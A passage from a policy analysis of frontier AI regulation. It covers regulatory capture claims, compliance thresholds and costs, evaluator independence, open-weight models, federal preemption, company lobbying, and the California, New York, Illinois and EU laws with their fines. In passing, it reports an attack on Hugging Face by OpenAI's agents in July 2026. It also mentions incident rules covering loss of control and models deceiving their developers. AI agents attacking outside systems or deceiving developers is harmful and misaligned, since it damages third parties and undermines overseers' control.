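Other critics think the companies want rules that are too weak. When Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws, Amodei opposed it and suggested a federal transparency standard. In *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, written during the same debate, Brennan, Kak and Myers West (2025) of the AI Now Institute feared that Congress would require companies to publish some information and then forbid the states to ask for more.

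Critics of these companies cite facial recognition as a precedent. In 2019, as calls grew for a ban on police use, several technology companies began to say they supported regulation. With Microsoft's support, Washington State then passed a law that provided for optional audits and consultation instead of a ban.

Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), a study of how companies influence AI regulation. The experts worried mainly that regulatory capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or rules that favoured some goals over others. Fifteen described companies influencing which problems policymakers discuss, 13 mentioned direct advocacy, and 10 pointed to influence over academic research. The study is small and records what informed people worried about in 2024, so it can't establish how often capture happens.

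Companies that wanted to burden small competitors would ask for expensive duties and a threshold low enough to cover those competitors. Companies that wanted approval without changing much would ask for rules that match what they already do, and for a ban on stricter ones. The companies' actual proposals partly fit each description.

### Who would have to comply

The proposed thresholds have generally been high.

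| Proposal | Developers it would cover |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 (examples) | Annual revenue of about $100 million, or about $1 billion a year in research or capital spending, among other criteria |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending a year |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | A "handful" of well-resourced laboratories with the most capable systems |
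| FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in development spending over three years |

The 2025 examples come from Anthropic's transparency proposal, and the bill's threshold comes from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill. Anthropic raised its proposed revenue threshold fivefold in a year, which a company trying to bring small rivals under the rules would be unlikely to do. But Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold over about the same time, so the threshold fell by almost two thirds relative to that revenue.

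The computing threshold excludes fewer companies than it may seem to, so small firms are exempt mainly because of the financial condition. An Nvidia H100, a chip introduced in 2022, performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. Reaching 10²⁵ operations takes about seven million chip-hours, which cost roughly $14 million at $2 an hour. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast in 2025 that between 103 and 306 models would pass this level by the end of 2028.

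The makers of small custom models that Sacks refers to would have no duties under Anthropic's framework. A company that adapts a model for hospitals on a budget of a few million dollars meets neither condition. The charge of self-protection would be stronger if lawmakers later lowered the threshold. Anthropic proposes that an agency review the threshold at least once a year, with advice from industry and others.

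Ambitious challengers are the firms most likely to suffer. Anthropic's head of state and local government relations told WIRED that it was hard to imagine a start-up reaching the $500 million threshold, but WIRED replied that a handful arguably could. A company with AI revenue of $50 million that doubles every year would reach it in a little over three years. One that starts at $100 million and grows tenfold a year, as Anthropic did in 2024, would reach it in about eight months.

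A start-up can also cross the research threshold before it sells anything. Safe Superintelligence, which had no product on sale, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025. If it spent that money in less than three years and trained a large enough model, it would have the same duties as Google.

#### Regulating companies or models

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that a law should cover companies rather than individual models, and should identify them by something like their yearly research spending. Much of the danger comes from how a company behaves. It can protect its weights badly or use an unreleased model carelessly, and a rule triggered by one model's release could miss both. Training methods also become more efficient, so a fixed FLOP threshold soon covers a different kind of model. Research spending better indicates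 which companies are trying to reach the frontier, and a threshold based on it would exempt a start-up that happens to train one large model cheaply.

A rule based on spending would not apply to a small company, even one that built a dangerous model. It could also burden a rich company whose research has little to do with dangerous capabilities. Anthropic's proposal avoids that burden by covering only large companies with large models, but it leaves more gaps, because it exempts a start-up with a large model and a rich company whose dangerous model took less than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Anthropic concedes that lawmakers may later need a threshold based on capability.

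OpenAI wants rules "proportionate to capabilities and risks" and also wants them to apply only to well-resourced laboratories. These aims conflict if a small company catches up with the frontier. A test based only on capability would cover the company at once, while a test of resources would give it time to grow and compete without the duties its larger rivals have.

### What compliance would cost

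Nobody has published a reliable estimate of what these proposals would cost, but an example shows how much the cost might matter. Suppose a covered developer employs 40 people to comply, at $500,000 each a year, and spends $5 million a year on an outside evaluator and another $5 million on computing for tests. Compliance would then cost it $30 million a year.

| Developer | Yearly revenue or spending | $30 million as a share |
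|---|---|---|
| Just over the revenue threshold | $500 million in revenue | 6% |
| No sales, just over the research threshold | $1 billion in research spending | 3% |
| As large as Anthropic in July 2026 | $65 billion in annualised revenue | 0.05% |

Complying costs about twice as much as the computing for a single training run at 10²⁵ FLOP. But the duties apply only to companies that spend or earn far more than that, so the cost is unlikely to keep them from training a model.

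Sacks is still right that the burden is unequal. For the company at the revenue threshold, a cost of 6% of revenue could take most of its profit. If half of each additional dollar of sales is profit, the company needs another $60 million in sales to recover that cost. A company that doubles every year would add that much in about two months, so unlike a French manufacturer with 49 employees, it has little reason to stop growing at $499 million.

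The costs could be much higher if evaluators charged every developer what the richest can pay. The American Conservative claims that Anthropic has hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. That is $200 million a year, which would be 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue but 40% of the revenue of a company at the threshold. Anthropic's framework would not require a contract of that size, but a law that made every developer hire the same kind of evaluator might. Anthropic suggests public or pooled funding for evaluators, which would reduce this problem if large developers contributed most of the money.

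### Who chooses the evaluators

The criticism of METR's ties is a reason to choose evaluators carefully, whatever Amodei's motives. Anthropic's framework contains several safeguards that the Gujarat trial supports. Evaluators would have to disclose their funding and conflicts of interest, and could not have a financial stake in the developer. The government could rate them and assign the best at random, particularly in serious cases. But these are recommendations that a law could leave out. The FRONTIER Act would let each developer choose its own licensed verifier, so verifiers might compete for customers by being lenient, as New York's garages did.

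Evaluators who favoured Anthropic could harm its rivals by judging them too harshly, or harm the public by judging Anthropic too gently. Random assignment helps prevent gentle treatment of Anthropic, but it doesn't fully protect rivals, because a biased evaluator might be assigned to one of them. A public agency with its own staff would depend less on the foundations that fund AI safety research. Anthropic says such an agency could eventually replace private evaluators.

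### Open-weight models

A rule can apply equally to open and closed models and still burden open ones more. A company that sells access to a closed model can block dangerous requests, watch how customers use it and shut it down. Once people have downloaded an open-weight model, they can remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall it. Under Anthropic's framework, the test would be how much risk remains after safeguards, so an open model would be more likely to fail than a closed one with the same abilities. An order to restrict a model already in use would also have almost no effect on an open one.

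Anthropic has a commercial interest in this difference, because free models compete with the models it sells access to. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign an open letter urging Washington not to restrict open-weight models. OpenAI and Google signed, although they also depend on selling closed models.

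Amodei denied that Anthropic wanted a ban, and in a statement the company published he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a "public good". He also said that forbidding American companies to use Chinese models would protect American developers from competition without stopping criminals, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*. His rejection of a measure that would have helped his company counts against the charge that it wants rules to protect itself.

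But Amodei called for compulsory safety tests for all models, open and closed, Shepard and Eastland reported in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*. If he meant literally all models, small open-weight developers would have to pay for tests from which Anthropic's own framework exempts them. If the framework's thresholds applied, the main American company affected would be one like Meta, which can easily afford the tests. But if its best model failed them, Meta might have to keep the model closed, and its customers would lose a free alternative.

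Lehane promises to avoid this. He doesn't want safety policy to become "open-weights policy by another name", and says most open models compete on cost and control rather than at the frontier. That makes the conflict small today. It would grow if an open model became dangerously capable, because lawmakers would then have to either accept the risk or treat the model more strictly.

### Federal law and the states

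The US Constitution allows Congress to override state laws, a power called preemption. A ban on state AI laws failed in the Senate in July 2025, but the Carnegie Endowment (2025) expected the idea to return. Supporters of a ban say that many different state rules will hold back innovation. Another argument, made in an article in the Yale Journal on Regulation, is that frontier AI threatens national security, so only the federal government should regulate it.

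Small companies have good reason to dislike 50 sets of rules. If ten states each required a separate report costing $200,000, a start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend a tenth of it on paperwork. This argument is weak against safety laws that cover only the largest developers, because the start-up would write no reports. It is much stronger against state laws on how businesses use AI, for instance in hiring, because those can apply to small firms.

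Federal law could set a floor that states may exceed or a ceiling that they may not. Brennan and colleagues fear a low ceiling. OpenAI's June blueprint would partly create one, because it would override state laws on frontier safety while denying the federal evaluator any power to block a model. But it would also go beyond disclosure by making evaluations and yearly audits compulsory.

Anthropic's position doesn't fit the idea that AI companies want a weak federal law to shield them from the states. It opposes federal preemption of state laws unless the federal law is at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework, and even then it would limit preemption to the particular duties that Congress had regulated. Amodei wrote in November, in a passage quoted by thezvi, that states should be free to go further in most areas.

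Congress may still settle the matter through a bargain. A preemption bill would need votes from several Democratic senators, so the Institute for Law & AI expects the bill's supporters to offer some substantive federal policy in return. Dean Ball's proposal in Hyperdimensional, *Be It Enacted*, shows what the exchange could look like. Developers with large research budgets would have to disclose how they evaluate and reduce risks, and states could not pass certain kinds of AI law for three years. If the disclosures proved too weak, states would have to wait for the three years to end or for Congress to act.

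### The lobbying record

OpenAI has changed its position several times.

| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | Altman told the Senate that regulation was "essential" |
| August 2024 | It opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill |
| March 2025 | It offered voluntary tests in return for protection from state rules |
| Autumn 2025 | It said it could "live with" SB 53, a California transparency law that had already passed |
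| June 2026 | It proposed compulsory federal evaluations and an end to state frontier-safety laws |
| September 2026 | It called for binding national rules and endorsed four more California bills |

The Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the March 2025 offer also included protection from liability. In September 2026, Lehane wrote that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53, which overstates its earlier position that it could live with the law. He also wrote that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of the four new bills. According to The Standard, OpenAI had lobbied against some of them.

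Brennan and colleagues think companies support regulation when it is popular and drop it when the political mood changes. OpenAI's record up to 2025 fits this well. Lehane attributes the company's latest change of position to a recent jump in AI capabilities, but the change also came after the break-in at Hugging Face, while Congress was already drafting rules. A company that expects a law whether or not it supports one has reason to help write it. The theory that OpenAI wants rules to raise its rivals' costs explains its record less well, because it spent much of 2024 and 2025 opposing or trying to avoid binding rules.

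Anthropic has been more consistent, though not completely. Amodei recommended a testing and auditing regime to the Senate in 2023, when the company was small. In 2024, Anthropic asked California to remove parts of SB 1047, including the power to punish developers before any harm had occurred. After amendments, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The company then backed transparency laws in California, New York and Illinois. Amodei says the form of the risks was too unclear before 2026 to justify stricter rules. His critics can answer that these laws also required little new disclosure from Anthropic, which already published most of the information.

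Google and Meta, the two richest developers, also opposed SB 1047, which suggests that expensive safety rules don't reliably protect large companies. They evidently expected to lose more from the bill than they would gain from the burden it would put on other developers.

The AI industry has funded both supporters and opponents of regulation. In 2025, a16z and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped start Leading the Future, a political fund with over $100 million that opposed Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act. OpenAI later listed that act among the laws it had supported. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation. Investors who speak for small companies also have their own interests. a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* presents its proposals as a way to help "Little Tech", but the firm has also invested in OpenAI and xAI.

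The laws that have passed suggest that AI companies have been better at keeping rules mild than at using harsh ones against competitors. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that mirror what the industry already does became law. This isn't proof of capture, because lawmakers may have copied existing practice knowing it was feasible.

### Asking for rules that hurt

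A company is more believable when it supports a rule that would burden it than when it supports one it already follows. Anthropic already publishes risk reports and hosts embedded evaluators, so a law requiring both would burden its rivals more than Anthropic. Its support for such a law would fit a wish to raise rivals' costs and a wish for a level playing field equally well.

The waiting period is a better test of whether the companies are protecting themselves, because the rule Amodei wants would add 46 to 76 days per generation of models to the 14 days his own company already waits voluntarily. The rule's effect on competition depends on who has to wait. A leading company interested only in its position would want the wait to apply to every developer near the frontier, because it would then keep its lead. If only models that advance the frontier triggered the wait, followers could catch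 up.

Sacks accused the companies in September of wanting a regulatory process that "supersedes product liability", according to Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) complained that Amodei's first essay left out liability, which grows with the harm a product does, whereas audits cost a large company little. But Anthropic had written in June that obeying the rules should not give a company immunity, and Amodei repeated the point in November. OpenAI's blueprint rejects "blanket" protection from liability, which leaves room for narrower protection.

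Anthropic's warnings have also hurt its business. Ars Technica's *How Anthropic may have talked itself into an AI export ban* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the American government barred foreign nationals from using the company's newest models, and that critics accused Anthropic of helping to cause the ban by talking so much about danger. The Financial Times had counted about five words on risk, regulation or restrictions in every 1,000 that the company used that year, against 0.6 for OpenAI. The harm to its business makes a purely commercial explanation for the warnings less likely, but it doesn't prove sincerity, since a sales strategy can backfire. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Amodei and his co-founder Jack Clark "aren't faking it".

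Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for a law, because they had a duopoly at the frontier and said their lead was growing. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, and says the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents, according to Freedom Bunker. These releases weakened Sacks's argument, because Anthropic and OpenAI would have had to worry about Google even if they had both agreed to slow down.

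The cartel charge applies more to voluntary coordination than to Amodei's five principles. Under those principles, a public authority would set the limits and companies would still compete on price. But in September he also wanted companies to set standards together while they waited for legislation, The Indian Express reports in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Lehane likewise wants industry standards "with or without government support". The companies would then decide how fast to go, and customers would have little protection if that pace mainly saved the companies money.

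### Motive and effect

Companies can want a law for selfish reasons that have nothing to do with small rivals. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, in August 2026 the Trump administration was regularly blocking the release of frontier models on criteria it did not specify. Any developer would rather have known rules and a right of appeal. Anthropic has particular reason to want the ban on political favouritism in its framework because it has quarrelled with the White House, though the ban would also protect its competitors.

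A self-interested request can also benefit the public. DuPont, the largest producer of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, resisted limits on them for years, but in 1986 it supported an international limit, partly because it expected to sell the substitutes. The treaty that followed was good for DuPont's business, and the ozone layer has begun to recover.

Rules can entrench leading AI companies even when the people asking for them are sincere. Amodei may believe everything he says about open-weight models, but if a law set a standard that no capable open model could meet, closed developers would still face less competition. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that some safety experts consider his November proposals too weak and that two members of Congress want to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Neither lawmaker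 sells AI models, but a ban on building models more capable than today's could still leave the current leaders with the best models anyone may legally sell.

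## Do the AI laws passed so far bind the fastest developers?

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on catastrophic risks from frontier models, and the European Union regulates such models through its AI Act. These laws cover all the leading American developers. But the state laws mainly require a developer to publish a safety policy and follow it, and the developer decides what the policy says, so a company that wants to release quickly can comply by promising little. The European law requires more and allows much larger fines, though it also lets developers propose many of their own limits.

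| Law | Who has the main duties | What is due by release | Who checks | Maximum penalty | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ FLOP and revenue above $500 million | A public report summarising risk assessments | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | Since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same | The same | Attorney general and a new state office | $1 million, then $3 million per further violation | From January 2027 |
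| Illinois, SB 315 | The same | The same | Attorney general, a state agency and an auditor the developer hires | $1 million, then $3 million per further violation | From January 2027; safety policy and audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models above 10²⁵ FLOP | Evaluation and reduction of serious risks | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Since August 2025; fines since August 2026 |

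### Which developers count

The three state laws share most of their definitions, so a developer that prepares for one has largely prepared for the others. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's guide *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result a de facto national standard, because developers will offer the same models across the country.

Computing used for later fine-tuning counts toward the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. At $2 an hour for an H100 chip, reaching that threshold costs about $140 million, ten times the cost of reaching the European one. The revenue test covers the previous calendar year and includes all companies under common control, so a laboratory that belongs to a rich group, such as Google DeepMind, would meet the test even if it earned little itself.

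A new company with plenty of money but few sales can build a frontier model without meeting the full requirements of California's law. Safe Superintelligence, for example, could train one and owe the public only a basic report until its sales passed $500 million. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), that report gives the developer's website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions, but does not have to cover tests. Smaller frontier developers must also report critical incidents and must not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk, but the section on fines mentions only large developers. The New York and Illinois laws have the same gap.

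The test also uses last year's revenue, so a developer that earned $400 million last year and earns $4 billion this year keeps the lighter duties until January.

### Promises that developers write for themselves

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" and comply with it. The framework has to cover ten topics, including the capabilities the developer regards as dangerous, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators, the security of its model weights and the risks of using a model internally. The developer has to describe its approach to each topic, but the law doesn't set a minimum length for tests, specify which results should stop a release or require an outsider to run any of the tests.

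By the day of release, the developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, though SB 53 does not require it to use any. The law forbids the release of a model that did badly in these assessments only if the developer's own framework forbids it.

The more a developer promises in its framework, the more ways it has to break the law. If Company A promises to test each model for 90 days but stops after 80, it has broken its framework and the attorney general can sue. Company B, which promises 30 days and tests for 30, has obeyed the law despite testing for less than half as long as A.

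In the two-firm example based on Choi and colleagues' model, a firm earns 0.296 if it alone has to test before release, compared with 0.42 if both firms release early. A developer that writes a demanding framework puts itself at the same disadvantage if its rival writes a loose one, so developers have good reason to write loose frameworks.

A law of this kind could still help cautious developers if it made their promises believable. Company A might promise in its framework to test first as long as B promises the same. Measured as a fraction of what a monopolist would earn in the period, B would then earn 0.44 by promising and 0.42 by refusing, so it would promise. But either firm could gain 0.104 by breaking its promise. If a monopolist would earn $2 billion, that gain is about $200 million, far more than California's maximum fine of $1 million.

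Developers can also change their promises. SB 53 gives a company 30 days to publish and explain a material change to its framework. On its face, this lets a developer lower its standard, release a model and explain the change almost a month later. That delay is more than half of the seven weeks that a lead at the frontier typically lasts. A framework can also allow for lower standards in advance, as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does with its clause on rivals that release high-risk systems. A company that puts such a clause in the framework it files under the law can lower its standards when its rivals do and still comply.

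#### What the state laws do fix

The state laws do set a minimum for disclosure. A large developer would now break SB 53 if it published the safety documents for a new frontier model weeks after release, as Google and xAI did in 2025. The law exempts access given to others mainly to develop or evaluate a model. Google called its early release experimental, but it would be hard to argue that this exemption covers a chatbot open to the general public.

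Developers must also send the state a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. California and Illinois forbid them to punish safety staff who report a serious danger or a violation to the authorities. Employees often know about skipped tests before outsiders do, so this protection may expose more broken promises than the published reports do.

The laws define reportable incidents narrowly. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois, but theft of model weights or loss of control counts only if someone dies or is injured. Other incidents count if they cause catastrophic harm, which generally means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. Incidents in which a model deceives its developer also count if the deception shows a materially higher risk of such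 harm. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 may not have met any of these conditions.

In passing SB 53, the California Legislature found that publishing frameworks was already an industry practice among the major developers, but that not all of them reported consistently. The law therefore removes the advantage of not disclosing one's safety work, but leaves most of the advantage of doing less of it.

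### The minimum that New York dropped

New York's legislature originally passed a stricter version of the law in June 2025. As Bores described it, that version barred developers from releasing a model if their own tests found that it would create an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. The rule would have applied even if a developer left it out of its safety plan.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended act replaced the earlier text with one close to California's law and contains no ban on releasing unsafe models. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendment also cut the maximum fines by nine tenths. A first violation can now cost a developer at most $1 million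 instead of $10 million, and each later one at most $3 million instead of $30 million.

California had weakened its own bill in a similar way. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, changes to the bill cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and let developers give their assessments of internal use to the state confidentially instead of publishing them. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), which reproduces the bill's successive versions, shows that an earlier draft required yearly independent audits from 2030, a requirement missing from the final act.

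The original New York rule had weaknesses too. A developer that ran few tests would have found few reasons to hold a model back. In *AI Safety or Innovation Freeze*, law professor Martin Ebers objects that the bill gave no criteria for an appropriate safeguard, so developers could not know in advance what the state would accept. He also thinks companies that adapt a model for a particular use can often judge its dangers better than the original developer. The Disruptive Competition Project, the site that published his article, belongs to a trade association of technology companies.

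In *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand*, Salib (2025) defended the same vagueness. He argued that a general duty to act reasonably can work better than a list of required measures when nobody yet knows the best precautions, because the developer can choose whichever safeguard does the least harm to innovation. He also thought Congress was unlikely to pass a better law.

In the testing example, a duty to act reasonably would still have let a court judge Company B's 30 days of tests against the danger and what other developers did. Under SB 53, a court can judge them only against what B promised.

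New York kept some powers that California lacks. A new office in its Department of Financial Services can make rules to implement the act and may ask for more information than the act lists. Developers also have to describe "in detail" how they handle each topic. The office could use these powers to insist on fuller frameworks, which would make a weak one easier to recognise. But the act gives the office no clear power to reject a framework that is detailed but lax.

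From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement. The statement covers only names, addresses, owners and contacts, though the requirement to file resembles a licence. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, while a company earning $65 billion a year takes in about $178 million a day.

### Audits of the promise

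Illinois became the first state to require independent audits of AI developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes for the bill of 52 to 5 in the state Senate and 110 to 0 in the House.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must have relevant expertise and access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

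The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's section on frameworks and disclosure, but does not have to judge whether the framework is strict enough. If Company B promised 30 days of tests and ran them for 30 days, an auditor would report full compliance. Audits make it harder to break a promise secretly, so they help a developer that keeps its promises compete with one that makes the same promises and ignores them, but not with one that promises less.

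Illinois borrowed only part of what worked in the Gujarat trial. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and can choose another the following year. The state doesn't assign auditors at random or have anyone repeat a sample of their work. An auditor has only about a dozen possible clients, so losing one would matter to it, much as losing a regular customer would matter to a New York garage.

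The first audits are also some time away. If a lead at the frontier lasts about seven weeks, it will pass to a different developer about eight times between December 2026 and January 2028.

#### California's voluntary verifiers

In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two further bills that take a different approach to outside checks. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 sets out how independent verification organisations can assess AI systems, and AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence and integrity.

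SB 813 is a "voluntary flexible framework" that takes effect on 1 January, according to the office of its sponsor, Senator Jerry McNerney. A developer that wants to release quickly can decline to take part. Under an earlier draft, a new state commission would have written both minimum standards and more demanding "advanced" ones, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

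Voluntary assessment could reward careful developers if customers asked for it, as restaurant grades in Los Angeles rewarded clean kitchens. But the county made every restaurant display its grade, so a dirty restaurant could not hide its condition by refusing inspection. Customers also have little reason to ask for assessments of dangers that fall on other people. The registry may be more useful because it could help developers find qualified auditors when the Illinois requirement begins.

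### What the European Union requires

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The Act has no revenue threshold for these models, so a start-up whose model exceeds the computing threshold has the same basic duties as Google. The developer must evaluate the model, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

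The duty to reduce risks applies whatever the developer has promised, but the Act contains little detail on how much reduction is enough. Developers can find guidance on this in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission and which appeared in July 2025. Following the Code is voluntary, but it gives a company a recognised way to show that it obeys the Act.

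The Code's chapter on safety and security also relies on frameworks that developers write. They have to consider four dangers in particular: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each, they define levels of risk and say which they would accept. They should go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable, and they normally have to send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model by the time they release it. The Disruptive Competition Project notes that developers may use internal assessments instead of outside evaluations.

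A European developer can also set itself a low standard, but the Commission doesn't have to accept it. The Commission can request documents, run its own evaluation of the model and require the developer to reduce the risks. If necessary, it can restrict the model or have it withdrawn from the market. An American attorney general can sue a developer for breaking its framework, but not for writing a weak one. The Commission's advantage depends on whether it has staff who can tell an adequate safeguard from a poor one, and whether it is willing to use these powers against companies whose products many Europeans rely on.

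In the summer of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole Code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign any of it, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. This made Meta the only large American developer to reject the safety chapter. Meta must still comply with the Act, but it has to show in some other way that it does, and the Commission has warned that companies that haven't signed may receive more requests for information.

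### Fines and the value of a head start

The state fines are tiny relative to the largest developers' revenue. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to thezvi, so it took in the equivalent of the maximum $1 million fine about every eight minutes. A company with revenue of $500 million a year would need almost 18 hours, so the maximum fine is a larger share of revenue for the smallest firms that the state laws cover.

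In the earlier estimate, a two-week delay to a model that raises revenue by a tenth costs a company of OpenAI's size about $150 million. To fine the company that much, California would have to prove 150 violations at the maximum fine, and New York or Illinois would have to prove 51. Under the original RAISE Act, with fines of $10 million and $30 million, six violations would have been enough.

The maximum European fine rises with revenue, and would be about $2 billion for a company with annual revenue of $65 billion. If releasing a model two weeks early raised revenue by a tenth during those weeks, the company would gain about $250 million. The maximum fine would therefore outweigh the gain if the company saw more than about a one-in-eight chance of having to pay it. This threshold is the same for a company of any size, since both the gain and the fine are proportional to revenue.

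This calculation assumes stable revenue, but the European limit is based on turnover in the previous financial year. If a company's revenue triples in a year, the maximum fine falls to 1% of its current revenue, and the necessary chance rises to about 38%. Anthropic is growing faster than that. Its revenue in the first half of 2025 was about $1.2 billion. Even if it brought in $5 billion over the whole year, the largest possible fine in 2026 would be $150 million. A fine in 2027 could be much larger, because the company brought in about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026.

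A violation could cost a developer more than the fine. A state's lawsuit might make internal documents public, and customers who pay for reliability might leave. Anthropic now has public shareholders, who could sue if it misled them about its safety work. These costs are hard to predict but may well exceed $1 million. They are greatest for a company that markets itself as careful, so they are the weakest deterrent for a competitor that has never claimed to be careful.

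### Enforcement so far

The first well-known allegation under SB 53 came in February 2026. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against misalignment that its own framework required for models with "High" cyber capability. OpenAI had treated the model as its first at that level. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the requirement for models that could also act on their own for long periods. It said it was confident that it had complied.

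The dispute was about what OpenAI's own sentence meant, not whether the model was safe enough to release. OpenAI could avoid another such dispute by rewriting the sentence. The Midas Project could not sue because only the attorney general can seek a penalty in court under SB 53.

Anthropic responded to SB 53 by writing a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it files under the law, and it keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate document. thezvi takes this as proof that a developer will, if necessary, write one submission for the law and another "for real". A more innocent explanation is that a document that has to answer ten statutory questions may not suit a company's engineers. But the separation also limits what the state can easily enforce. If the scaling policy goes further than the compliance framework, Anthropic can fall short of the extra promises without breaking the framework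 it filed.

SB 53 forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, whichever document the statements appear in. So a company that publicly claimed to follow its voluntary policy while knowingly ignoring it would risk a fine.

The same rule gives some legal force to the voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026. Nobody can enforce the accord itself in court, and a developer that openly abandons its commitments faces no penalty. But California could fine a developer for falsely saying it still follows them. A developer could also copy the commitments into its California framework, where breaking them would be a violation, though it is not required to.

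Regulators elsewhere have had little time to enforce their laws. New York's act and the first parts of the Illinois act take effect in January 2027. The European Commission could not fine developers of general-purpose models until August 2026, and developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

Congress could still change these rules. Amodei was calling for a federal law at the end of November 2026, and SB 53 includes a provision that it does not apply where federal law overrides it. Even without such an override, California and New York can let developers follow an equivalent federal standard for reporting incidents. Illinois will accept federal rules in place of its own only if they also require independent audits.

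The Trump administration's blocking of releases restrained American developers in 2026 more than any of these laws did. It relied on the unspecified criteria that Americans for Responsible Innovation complained about. Blocking a release eliminates a developer's head start, which no state fine can do. But a developer that doesn't know the criteria can't tell which tests would satisfy them, or whether the government applies the same ones to its rivals.

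## What happens when competitors lie outside the law's reach?

No legislature can regulate every developer whose models compete with domestic ones. In the two-firm example based on Choi and colleagues' model, a law that requires only firm A to test first cuts A's profit from 0.42 to 0.296 and raises B's from 0.42 to 0.544.

The example assumes that both firms finish their products on the same day, but a firm that finishes earlier can use some of its lead for testing. Suppose A is seven months ahead of a rival that does no tests, and that six months alone on the market raises a firm's later market share from 50% to 70%, or about 3.3 percentage points per month.

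| Length of A's tests | A's head start | A's later market share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 months | 73% |
| 3 months | 4 months | 63% |
| 6 months | 1 month | 53% |
| 9 months | None; B is 2 months ahead | 43% |

Even with a lead, A loses the same share of the market for each month it spends testing, though it can test for almost seven months and still release first. B's untested product reaches customers on the same date whatever A does, so the law reduces only the danger from A's product.

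The result also depends on whether the law applies to foreign firms that sell in the regulated market. Suppose that market makes up 60% of world demand and the two firms are level again. If both have to test before selling there but can release early elsewhere, each earns 0.6 × 0.44 + 0.4 × 0.42 = 0.432, slightly more than the 0.42 it earns with no law. If A, as a domestic firm, has to test before selling anywhere, it earns only 0.382 and B earns 0.482. A would then be worse off than with no law unless the regulated market made up more than 86% of world demand.

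The EU's AI Act applies to any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever the developer is based.

### How far behind the outsiders are

American lawmakers worry most about Chinese competitors. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In November 2026, 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* put the gap at six and a half months, and Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that it might grow to nine months.

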